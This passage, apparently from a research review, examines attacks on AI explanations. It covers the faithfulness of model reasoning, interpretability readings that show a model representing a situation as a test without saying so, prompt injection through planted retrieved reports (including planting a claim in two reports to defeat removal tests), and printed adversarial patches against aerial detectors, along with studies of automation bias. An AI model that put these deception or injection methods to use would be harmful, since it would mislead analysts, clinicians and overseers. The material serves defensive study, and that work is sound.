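The training made unsafe responses easier to predict from the reasoning, but high mutual information between the two doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is faithful. Reasoning that only stated the answer in advance would predict it very well without explaining it.

### Readings of internal activity

If the written reasoning may leave out the cause, an obvious alternative is to look inside the network. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of a language model for this. The first turns an activation a into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training makes the rebuilt version â as close as possible to the original:

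a → description → â

It would be hard to rebuild the original from a description that left out most of the information, but the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative anyway. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, the method revealed cases in which the model's activity represented the situation as a test, although the model's text never mentioned this.

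Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether such readings help to identify causes. They started with odd behaviour in ordinary use and edited the prompt to find its cause. In one case, a model explaining a short piece of code misdescribed the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. The names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min", had caused the error, which appeared in only 1 of 30 responses after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

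They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. It made some predictions from the conversation alone and others with the help of one of three kinds of tool that read activations: natural language autoencoders, sparse autoencoders, and models trained to answer questions about activations. None of the tools improved the predictions. They usually picked up both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Descriptions from the natural language autoencoder explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

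All four researchers had helped to build at least one of these tools, so they had little reason to look for a negative result. The tools had worked better in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to have a hidden behaviour and asked an auditor to find it. Such behaviour tends to seem foreign to the conversation. In everyday use, the cause of a model's behaviour is often already in the prompt, and it is hard to tell which part mattered. Even so, Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says it has become more urgent to improve, test and deploy tools that inspect activations, because less of what a model works out may appear in its written reasoning.

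Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether a model can explain itself better than another model can. They trained two small models to predict the effect of edits on their own behaviour and on each other's. Each model predicted its own behaviour only as well as the other model did. When they trained models to write open-ended explanations instead, some were specific, confident and wrong. Writing a rationale in the first person therefore does not make it more trustworthy.

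### Hostile text in a retrieved document

Many assistants search a collection of documents and add the relevant ones to the prompt. The model receives its instructions, the user's question and the documents as one stretch of text, and it can't always tell them apart. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, by putting text into a document so that the model follows it as an instruction. A false statement that the model accepts as fact can do similar damage.

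Noppel's experiments showed that an attacker who wants to control both the label and the heat map for an image has to pursue two goals that can interfere with each other. But an attacker who targets a language model can supply both a conclusion and the reasons for it in a single passage of text. The model then recommends what the passage suggests and repeats its reasons. Checking the recommendation against the rationale doesn't reveal the error, because the two agree even though both are wrong. The same passage may also mislead a second model that reviews the same documents.

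The rationale may even be faithful. If it cites a particular report as the reason for the recommendation, and that report was the cause, the explanation is correct and the problem is the integrity of the data. In other cases, the planted text changes the answer but the rationale cites something else.

Young's hints give a rough idea of how often this could happen, since they were also short planted texts that pointed to a wrong answer. On average, they changed the answer in 20% of runs for the least susceptible model and 45% for the most susceptible. In about 30% of the cases where a written hint changed the answer, the reasoning failed to acknowledge the hint, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. But Young placed the hints next to the question, and text inside a long retrieved document might have more or less influence. Jia and Mu's test, which they offer as a stand-in for false content from retrieved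 documents, suggests that difficult questions are riskier.

Citations let readers who can open the cited reports catch invented sources and misquotations. A hostile report still passes this check, because it does contain the claim. A citation also doesn't show whether the model relied on the report or ignored others that disagree. Several citations add little support if the reports all copied the same source.

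### An analyst's assistant

Suppose an assistant reads twelve reports about two sites, including one from the aerial-image tool, and recommends which site a reconnaissance aircraft should photograph first. It recommends the northern site and cites report 7, which describes new fuel deliveries there. But an enemy planted report 7 to draw the aircraft away from the southern site. The citation is accurate and the rationale fits the recommendation, so an analyst in a hurry has no obvious reason to object.

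An analyst who doesn't accept the rationale as evidence can edit the input and run the assistant again, as Karvonen and colleagues did. If the assistant chooses the northern site in 18 of 20 runs with report 7 and in 3 of 20 without it, the recommendation depends on that report, and somebody should find out where it came from. The test can't show that report 7 is false, because a true and important report would produce the same result.

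An attacker can defeat the simplest version of this test by planting the claim in two reports, because removing either one leaves the other in place. Removing the twelve reports one at a time takes 240 runs, at 20 runs per report. Removing every pair takes another 1,320. Grouping the reports by origin and removing each group in turn takes fewer runs, but relies on the recorded origins being correct.

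None of this is possible unless the organisation has kept the right records.

| What to log | What to check |
|---|---|
| The full text of each report as the model received it, with its origin and time of retrieval | Who could have written or altered it, and whether it contains anything that reads like an instruction |
| The search terms and the reports the search left out | Whether the assistant missed reports that disagree |
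| The question, the standing instructions, the model version and its settings | Whether a repeat run uses the same system |
| The recommendation, rationale and citations | Whether each cited passage exists and supports the claim |
| The reasoning text, labelled as original, summarised or missing | Whether it mentions an influence that the rationale leaves out |
| The results of runs with reports removed | Which reports the recommendation depends on |
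| The analyst's decision and the checks behind it | Whether anyone verified the reports or simply accepted the rationale |

The reasoning text may be the hardest item to obtain. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares what AI vendors provide, found that OpenAI's reasoning models returned only summaries of their reasoning and that some Anthropic models omitted the reasoning by default. A summary written by a model could also leave out the cause of the recommendation. The organisation also has to protect the log, because anyone who can edit it could delete the planted passage and leave a recommendation that nobody can trace.

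## How much of the laboratory threat reaches systems in use?

Most of the attacks on explanations described so far are digital. The attacker edits pixel values directly and uses the model's gradients to choose the changes. An enemy who wants to hide a truck from the aerial tool usually can't do either, and may find it easier to cover the truck with a tarpaulin. To attack the model, they would have to learn about it or train a close copy, then put something in the camera's view that still works at a distance, from an odd angle and in bad weather.

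### Knowing the model

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 study from the US research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues measured how much less effective attacks are when the attacker has less information. They trained a small network to classify CIFAR-10 photographs, which it did with 73% accuracy, then attacked it digitally with different amounts of information.

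| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The model's parameters | 8% |
| The training data and the network's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

An attacker who knew neither of these built a substitute model and altered images to fool it. The same images also fooled the real model, so secrecy gave little protection in this test. It might give more against better attacks, because Zhang and colleagues used a simple one-step method that doesn't take full advantage of knowing the parameters.

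A military model may also be less secret than its owners think. Many detectors start from a published model that the developer retrains on a few hundred local images, and an attacker can download the same starting point. If the service returns gradient maps, the attacker can use them to help copy the rest of the model.

### Printed patterns seen from the air

Zhang and colleagues attached printed patches to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They assumed that the attacker knew everything about the three detectors. Digital versions of the patches had cut detection to nearly zero. The printed ones caused errors at low altitude, where, for example, the detectors detected the Jeep as two objects, but they stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres).

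The main obstacle is resolution. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed decals for vehicle roofs seen from almost directly above. With a decal 2 metres wide, made up of 256 columns of coloured cells, and an image in which each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, the number of columns per pixel is

256 × 0.056 / 2.0 ≈ 7.2

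The camera blends those seven columns into one colour, so a fine pattern disappears. Shrestha and colleagues therefore restricted the decal to coarse patterns and to colours their printer could reproduce.

In simulation, the attack had a success rate of 0.121. The printed decals had no detectable effect, but the test could only show that their success rate was below 0.133, so they may have worked as well as the simulated ones. Shrestha and colleagues also found that much of the apparent success against detectors came from putting any object on the roof, whatever its pattern.

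Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, had more success with a physical attack on a detector whose parameters they knew. In digital tests, the best layout was strips around the car, which reduced the detector's confidence that an object was there by up to 85.5% on average. In physical tests, a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof reduced confidence by 66% to 80% and worked better than the strips, so an attacker who relied on simulation would have chosen the wrong layout.

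*ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence against patches on car roofs. The main experiments used a fixed camera overlooking a street. The researchers retrained the detector on images with blacked-out backgrounds and random patches on the cars. On a scale from 0 to 1, the detector's confidence under attack was up to 0.32 higher than with the best earlier defences, and it stayed above 0.90 without an attack. Tests with printed patches confirmed the improvement. The defence needed fewer than 1,000 labelled images, which matters for a military user with few pictures of the vehicles it is looking for.

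How well a patch works probably depends heavily on viewing conditions. A fixed camera records each roof from a similar distance and angle, while a reconnaissance drone may record it from any distance or angle. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) concluded that patch attacks were not a serious threat to overhead detectors, at least with the models and methods of the time. That conclusion still seems reasonable for high-altitude surveillance, but it may be too optimistic for a low or fixed camera.

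Video makes it harder to hide a vehicle. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a patch that works in 99% of frames would still leave the vehicle detectable once every 3.3 seconds (at 30 frames per second). This assumes that failures are spread evenly through the video, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the patch could also work for a minute and then fail for several frames in a row.

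Adding radar also helps, because a printed patch doesn't affect it. An enemy can confuse radar by placing metal reflectors on vehicles. In simulation, these lowered a detector's accuracy score from 57% to 32%, and retraining the detector on images with reflectors restored it to 56%. But several sensors are only useful if the software combines them well. Zhang and colleagues cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 although it had a camera, radar and a laser scanner. The software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times in 5.6 seconds and discarded the tracking history each time.

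None of these researchers tried to move a heat map with a printed pattern. Shrestha and colleagues used Grad-CAM to study how their decals worked, and found that a decal suppressed the evidence for the vehicle underneath it instead of drawing the model's attention. A defence that searches heat maps for suspicious bright spots could easily miss such a decal. If the aerial tool only explains the vehicles it flags, it also gives the analyst no heat map for a truck it misses.

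Decoys differ from hidden objects because the tool flags them, and the analyst then looks at the explanation. The RAND study left decoys for later work, so its reassuring conclusion applies only to hidden objects.

### Roads and hospitals

The best-known physical attack is on road signs. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a research classifier misread it in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. In 2025, Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against one system, but they often failed against others. Many of these systems keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, so an attack meant to hide a sign fails if the system detects the sign even briefly.

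Much of the other research on driving uses simulators. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, includes tests on simulated trucks, chosen because flat patches fit on their sides. Simulators make it easy to vary the viewpoint, but they can't show whether a patch's colours will print accurately.

Medical images are digital by the time a model reads them, so an attacker doesn't need to print anything, but does need access to the hospital's network or archive. In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues gained this access, with a hospital's permission, by connecting a small computer to a scanner's network link and intercepting the scans. They also used a neural network to add tumours to lung scans or remove them, and both radiologists and a screening model usually accepted the altered scans as real.

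An explanation wouldn't have helped here, because a heat map that highlighted the added tumour would have been faithful to a forged scan. An attacker with this much access might also replace the stored heat map instead of altering the scan, which requires no knowledge of the model.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers rarely use mathematically designed inputs, because they have easier ways to get what they want. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites them for the view that ordinary cyber attacks on a system's AI components are often more practical than such inputs once an attacker has access to the system. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) similarly calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial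 attacks on Air Force systems.

The RAND study provides some direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues tried to stop a model from identifying speakers in recordings of Mandarin Chinese.

| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Gradient-based attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Reducing the sampling rate by only 10% lowered speaker recognition accuracy a lot, and human listeners didn't notice the change. Comparing this method with the gradient-based attack is somewhat unfair to the latter, which its inventors designed to fool transcription software, not speaker recognition. The gradient-based attack was also much harder to detect than the cruder methods, but it needed full knowledge of the model and didn't work reliably over the air.

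The tyres on Russian bombers may be another example of a cheap method. Satellite images from 2023 show car tyres laid across the wings of parked aircraft. There is little doubt that crews put them there, but their purpose is less certain. A NATO official told CNN that year that they were probably meant to protect against drones. In 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings make a plane difficult for many computer-vision models to recognise. If the tyres do confuse image matching, the crews probably discovered this without using gradient-based methods. Moore is a well-placed source, but she gave no test results with her public remark, and it doesn't show that the tyres have ever caused a weapon to miss.

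The opposing argument is that armed forces face a different kind of attacker, a state that can steal a model, buy the same detector from the same supplier, or capture a drone and test camouflage against it for months. A state also has a strong motive, since one camouflage pattern could hide a fleet of vehicles if many systems use the same model. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, warned in 2019 that armed forces were attractive targets and becoming more vulnerable as they adopted AI.

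These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Apruzzese and colleagues describe what attackers usually do, while the warning about states concerns what a few attackers could do if it were worth the effort. A state that has already broken into a network may still prefer to use a printed pattern, because defenders can discover and close an intrusion, while a pattern on a roof leaves no trace in the network. Designing such patterns also takes less expertise as the tools improve, so past behaviour is an uncertain guide to future attacks.

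The argument affects where defenders should spend money. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that the design of the surrounding system and process can control much of the risk even if the model remains fragile. Examples include adding a second sensor and having people occasionally check images the tool has passed as empty.

### GARD and SABER

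DARPA has run two programmes on this problem. The first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), developed defences and tools for testing them. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that GARD was due to end in the 2024 fiscal year and had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. Turek, by then deputy director of the DARPA office responsible, said GARD had built state-of-the-art defences against noise and physical attacks, but gave no figures.

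GARD's tests were partly digital. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) notes that the seventh evaluation pasted patches into finished images from a driving simulator. The follow-up work placed the patches inside the simulated scene, where weather and nearby objects affected how they looked. A defence that passed the evaluation may therefore have faced patches that would look different on a real street, and the evaluation alone can't show whether this made them easier or harder to defend against.

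GARD's manager, Bruce Draper, said in ZDNET's *These experts are racing to protect AI from hackers* that there was very little adversarial AI in practice, but that it would probably grow as AI became more valuable.

The second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), tests whole systems in the field. According to DARPA's *SABER*, it was needed because nobody had demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the risks to AI on the battlefield were largely unknown. A red team, which plays the enemy, can combine physical objects, adversarial inputs, cyber attacks and electronic warfare. DARPA's *SABER Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that the team will receive different amounts of information about the target in different tests. This should show how much secrecy protects a system in the field, which the CIFAR-10 experiment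 could only suggest.

Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, describes two nine-month exercises, the first against a self-driving ground vehicle and the second against a drone. In each, the red team receives a score:

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, rescaled so that they can be added to P, and the weights θ sum to 1. Suppose an attack slows the vehicle from 20 to 12 km/h, which makes P 0.6, and suppose T is 0.5 and C is 0.4. With equal weights, the weighted sum is 0.5 and the score is 2. DARPA wants the score to rise by 40% from the first experiment of each exercise to the last, which here means from 2 to 2.8.

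The red team could reach this target without doing any more damage. If it halved the time and cost but still slowed the vehicle only to 12 km/h, the score would be about 2.86. The score is useful for showing how much less time and money an attack takes, but time, cost and damage need to be reported separately. For the drone, Bastian's slides list the mission failure rate as the figure measured under attack. Read literally, this would give a more successful attack a lower score, so DARPA presumably means the success rate.

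SABER has apparently not published any results yet. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced in May that it had won a two-year contract to develop physical attacks for the programme, so the main findings may not appear until 2028. The programme plans to measure speed and mission success, which would not show whether an attack had also misled a person relying on the system's explanations.

### Has anyone attacked an explanation in the field?

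None of these studies and programmes documents an attack on an AI system's explanation outside a test. This is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened. An organisation that keeps no record of its heat maps would find it hard to notice one, and a military victim would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

The closest historical case is Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010 that didn't involve AI. It damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges by changing their speed. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (Malikussaid and Sutiyo, 2025) recounts that it also replayed recordings of normal operation to the people in the control room. The attackers evidently thought deceiving the operators was worth the extra work. But they did this by taking over the data shown on the screen, which is also how an attacker with network access would most easily falsify a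 heat map.

### Civilian and military conditions

The two example tools face different attackers under different conditions.

| | Chest X-ray reader | Aerial-image tool |
|---|---|---|
| Likely attacker | A fraudster, a criminal group or an employee | An enemy state |
| Easiest access | The hospital network or a supplier | Objects and paint in view of the camera |
| Secrecy | Low if many hospitals can buy the same tool | Higher, until the enemy captures or copies the model |
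| Time pressure | Usually enough time for a second reading | Sometimes only seconds, at a moment the enemy may choose |
| Withdrawing the tool | Radiologists can read the scans without it | Analysts may have far more images than they can check |

The most important difference between civilian and military use may be how easily people can stop using the tool. A hospital that suspects tampering can switch the tool off and accept slower work. In the RAND scenario, people can examine only a small share of the incoming images, so switching the tool off means leaving most of them unread. Zhang and colleagues compare the situation to radar in the Second World War, when both sides repeatedly defeated each other's equipment and the side that noticed and adapted faster had the advantage. They estimate that a software fix can be deployed within hours, but that developing countermeasures takes days to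 weeks and retraining staff takes weeks. The time needed to notice an attack varies widely and depends partly on luck and on how often people check the results.

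## Do explanations make high-stakes decisions safer?

Even a faithful, untampered heat map may not help a patient, because the radiologist may ignore or misread it. Researchers have tested how much explanations help by giving people AI advice with and without explanations. The studies measured several outcomes, which are easy to confuse.

The most obvious outcome is accuracy, meaning how often the person and the AI together reach the right decision. Appropriate reliance is narrower. It means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of people who watch for cyber attacks on drones, uses one ratio for right advice and another for wrong advice:

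relative AI reliance = wrong answers corrected after right advice / all wrong answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right answers kept despite wrong advice / all right answers that met wrong advice

Suppose a radiologist diagnoses 100 X-rays before seeing an AI tool's output. On 20 of them the radiologist is wrong and the tool is right, and the radiologist corrects 15, which gives an AI reliance of 0.75. On another 10 the radiologist is right and the tool is wrong, and the radiologist keeps the right answer on only 4, which gives a self-reliance of 0.4. With 15 corrections and 6 new errors, accuracy rises by 9 percentage points, even though the radiologist usually accepts the tool's wrong advice. If an attacker made the tool wrong on 40 of the X-rays that the radiologist reads correctly, a radiologist who accepted wrong advice at the same rate would make 24 new errors, more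 than the 15 corrections.

Detecting tampering means noticing that somebody has altered the model, its advice or the explanation. A radiologist can reject a wrong diagnosis without suspecting an attack, so nobody investigates the tool and it goes on to mislead a colleague.

### Accuracy with and without explanations

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the trial closest to the X-ray example. In an online survey, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They saw two cases without AI, three with an ordinary model and three with a deliberately biased one. A random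 half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave any patient aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted bones instead of lungs, because low bone density is a sign of age. The maps accurately showed what the model was relying on, and so gave clinicians a visible reason to distrust the prediction.

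Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The table shows how far the advice changed this, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost to the biased models, a difference that wasn't statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). The maps may have slightly worsened clinicians' performance or recovered more than half of the loss, but even at the upper end of that range, clinicians would have done better without AI.

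The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reports that most of the loss came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient didn't have. Jabbour told the publication that the team made the heat maps obviously wrong and expected clinicians to notice. Radiologists might have noticed more often, and clinicians might be more careful with a real patient than in an online survey. The accuracy figures also don't show whether clinicians overlooked the odd heat maps or noticed them and followed the prediction anyway.

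In a newer and much smaller study of treatment decisions, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026), eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients. They chose first without AI, then with an AI-recommended dose, and then with that dose and an explanation of which factors had raised or lowered it. A panel of three specialists supplied the reference doses.

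| Assistance | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

Adding the explanation to the dose didn't significantly improve the clinicians' accuracy, but their confidence kept rising. They were significantly more accurate than with no assistance only when they saw both the dose and the explanation, and the less experienced clinicians accounted for most of that gain. The clinicians saw the same patients in each round, at least a week apart, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

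In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated how far pregnancies had progressed. A model's predictions reduced their average error, but adding explanations did not significantly change their reliance on the model or their trust in it. These averages may hide differences between clinicians. Those who found the explanations helpful became more confident about some estimates and less confident about others, as we would expect if they were using the explanations to judge each case.

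Some evidence is more favourable. It shows that explanations can help, though a hospital can't assume that a particular one will. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes one in which the researchers varied whether the AI's advice was right. Clinicians who saw explanations were better than those who didn't at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. The review found 11 studies in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence, but three of them also found problems such as over-reliance, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

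### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting advice that deserves more trust. Both errors matter in military use because analysts gain little from a tool if they have to check every output, but an attacker could manipulate the outputs unnoticed if nobody checks them.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries a simple version of a military task. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to look at an aircraft's wings and tail and decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

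Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI may therefore make people more willing to follow its advice. But the figures include switches to the right answer, so they measure willingness to follow advice and are only an indirect measure of automation bias.

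Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young adults from the earlier survey who had some university education. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials with AI advice, and the civilians did so in 9.0%. In trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

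This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training made the difference. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the civilians in 2022, and many people learned about AI in between. Cadets are also at the start of their careers, and an online exercise has none of the pressure of combat.

The study's figure for algorithm aversion calls for more caution. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of trials. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should be about 524 cadet trials with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9). The reported total is 516, so it apparently includes trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. Cadets who were already right had no reason to switch, so many of the trials counted as rejections may not have been rejections.

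Neither experiment included explanations, so neither can show whether a heat map would help an image analyst. Civilian research gives some reason for concern. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, reports that rule-based and example-based explanations often made people rely more on predictions, even wrong ones. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis, gives a similar warning. But *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a systematic review in which confusing explanations sometimes lowered clinicians' trust or had no effect on it.

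In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of sleep recordings, participants gave an average trust score of 7.3 to an AI without explanations and 8.8 to one with them. They rated their confidence in their own manual work at 8.4, so on average they trusted the AI with explanations slightly more than themselves. The researchers concluded that this trust was misplaced for one participant who performed poorly.

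Making people decide before they see the advice can reduce over-reliance, according to evidence cited in *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*. But *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, an experiment in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, found that delaying the advice didn't significantly improve overall performance. When participants could choose whether to see the advice, those who asked for it were more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. Those who didn't ask did better when the AI was wrong and worse when it was right, so the effects roughly cancelled out. They might not cancel out for the aerial tool if an enemy found a way to make it wrong more often.

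### Do people notice a misleading explanation?

Several researchers have deliberately deceived participants. In *Deceptive AI Explanations*, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) used film reviews that a network had classified as positive or negative. In the deceptive cases, they reported the opposite classification and highlighted words that supported it. For example, they might label a favourable review "negative" and highlight its few critical words.

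Of 200 people recruited online, 60 were excluded for answering too quickly or always giving the same answer. The remaining 140 gave 3,500 ratings of whether they agreed that the classification was correct, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.74 for honest cases and 3.58 for deceptive ones. This difference was statistically significant but tiny, even though anybody could have caught the deception by reading the review.

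Schneider and colleagues had no group that saw false labels without highlighted words, so participants may have accepted the labels regardless of the highlighting. The question was also about the classification, not tampering, so the experiment measured whether people rejected wrong outputs, which is only part of detecting an attack.

Schneider and colleagues also trained software to detect deception from many reviews, classifications and explanations at once. Its accuracy exceeded 90% when the alterations were large but rarely reached 60% when they were very small, compared with 50% for guessing. They proved that some consistent lies are undetectable without outside knowledge. For example, if a system calls every cat a dog and always gives reasons suitable for a dog, somebody who doesn't know what either animal looks like can't discover the lie.

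Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested people with legal training. They built a model that used defendants' race and gender to advise judges on bail, which all the law students they had surveyed considered unacceptable. The model was itself a readable set of rules, so they could show some students the real rules and others misleading summaries that left out race and gender. These summaries still predicted the model's decisions almost perfectly, because other information about the defendants was correlated with both.

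Each of 41 law students saw one version and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Agreement with the model | Students who trusted it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| A summary that included race, gender and relevant factors such as earlier failures to appear in court | 98.9% | 10% |
| A summary without race, gender or those relevant factors | 97.3% | 70% |
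| A summary with those relevant factors but without race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

With about ten students per version, one person changing their mind could shift a percentage by around 10 points, but the gap between roughly 10% and at least 70% is still hard to attribute to chance. The study measured whether people would approve a model, which is a kind of appropriate reliance, but it didn't test individual bail decisions. Six other students could ask for different summaries of the model, such as how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted the model.

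Language models make misleading reasons much easier to produce. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed more than 200 people AI answers with explanations. Participants said they trusted wrong answers with persuasive explanations nearly as much as right answers with ordinary ones. The most effective deceptions resembled expert writing, with citations or statistics and a neutral tone. They worked best on harder tasks. People who repeatedly caught misleading explanations gradually trusted the AI less, but a run of honest ones restored their trust. An attacker who is caught could therefore regain trust by providing honest explanations for a while. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), people who rated the accuracy of statements were also vulnerable to deceptive explanations.

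The insulin study included a test closer to an attack on a clinical tool. In ten cases, He and colleagues kept the recommended dose but scrambled its explanation without telling the clinicians. The benefit of the AI's help shrank or reversed, especially for junior clinicians. But the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so the result could partly reflect clinicians rightly becoming less confident. The scrambling was also random, whereas a deliberate attack would probably produce more plausible explanations.

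### Should high-stakes systems be interpretable?

The results matter for a dispute over whether organisations should have to explain their AI systems' decisions. In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. She reasoned that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, while a simpler one must be wrong in places the reader can't identify. Rudin also disputes the assumption that black boxes are more accurate, especially for tables of data with meaningful columns.

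The bail experiment supports Rudin's distrust of post-hoc explanations. A summary that matched 98.2% of the model's decisions left out the fact that mattered most to the students, and nearly all the students who saw the real rules rejected the model.

But a readable model helps only if people recognise what is wrong with it. The law students had already said that race was unacceptable, and the word "race" appeared in the rules. The clinicians in the X-ray trial had to work out that colour over the bones meant the model was judging age. An interpretable model might not have helped them much more if it showed its workings only as coloured patches.

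Engineers can settle whether an interpretable model is as accurate as a black-box model for a particular task by building both and comparing them. The interpretable XSEC network came close to the accuracy of the best alternative on tables of security data. Images are harder for interpretable models, although Rudin and others designed one, ProtoPNet, for them.

### Is tested reliability enough?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine shouldn't give up accuracy for the sake of explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and were right to because it worked. Convincing theories about why a treatment should work have also turned out to be wrong. On this view, a hospital should mainly ask how well a tool performs, for which patients, and how carefully it has been tested.

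The X-ray trial gives some support to London's view. Replacing the ordinary model with a biased one lowered clinicians' accuracy by 14.2 percentage points without heat maps and by 13.5 with them. Adding heat maps changed accuracy by only about 2 points with either model. Jabbour and colleagues made the bias extreme, but the result still gives a hospital with a limited budget reason to put testing the model first.

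The analogy with aspirin is weaker when there is an attacker, because the attacker chooses when a backdoor's trigger appears. Good test results are evidence of safety only under conditions similar to those in the test.

People may also accept claims about testing too readily. The West Point cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers said the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and 4.6% when they said testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the cadets were trusting only a claim about testing. In the field, they would need some assurance that the claim was true.

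### Do soldiers need explanations?

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, responds to the view that weapon systems shouldn't contain unexplainable AI. Wood argues that many autonomous weapons contain no AI, or only simple AI that is easy to explain. Where the AI is opaque, explanations mainly help the people who design and fix it. Operators in the field benefit more from training with the system, and an explanation could make them careless by suggesting that mistakes are unlikely.

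The last point fits the civilian evidence. In the insulin study, explanations raised confidence but didn't significantly improve accuracy compared with showing the recommended dose alone. In the sleep study, they raised trust above people's confidence in their own work. The aircraft experiments can't test Wood's claim about operators because they included no explanations. Researchers could settle much of this by giving trained analysts right and wrong advice, with and without explanations, and measuring how often they followed each kind of advice.

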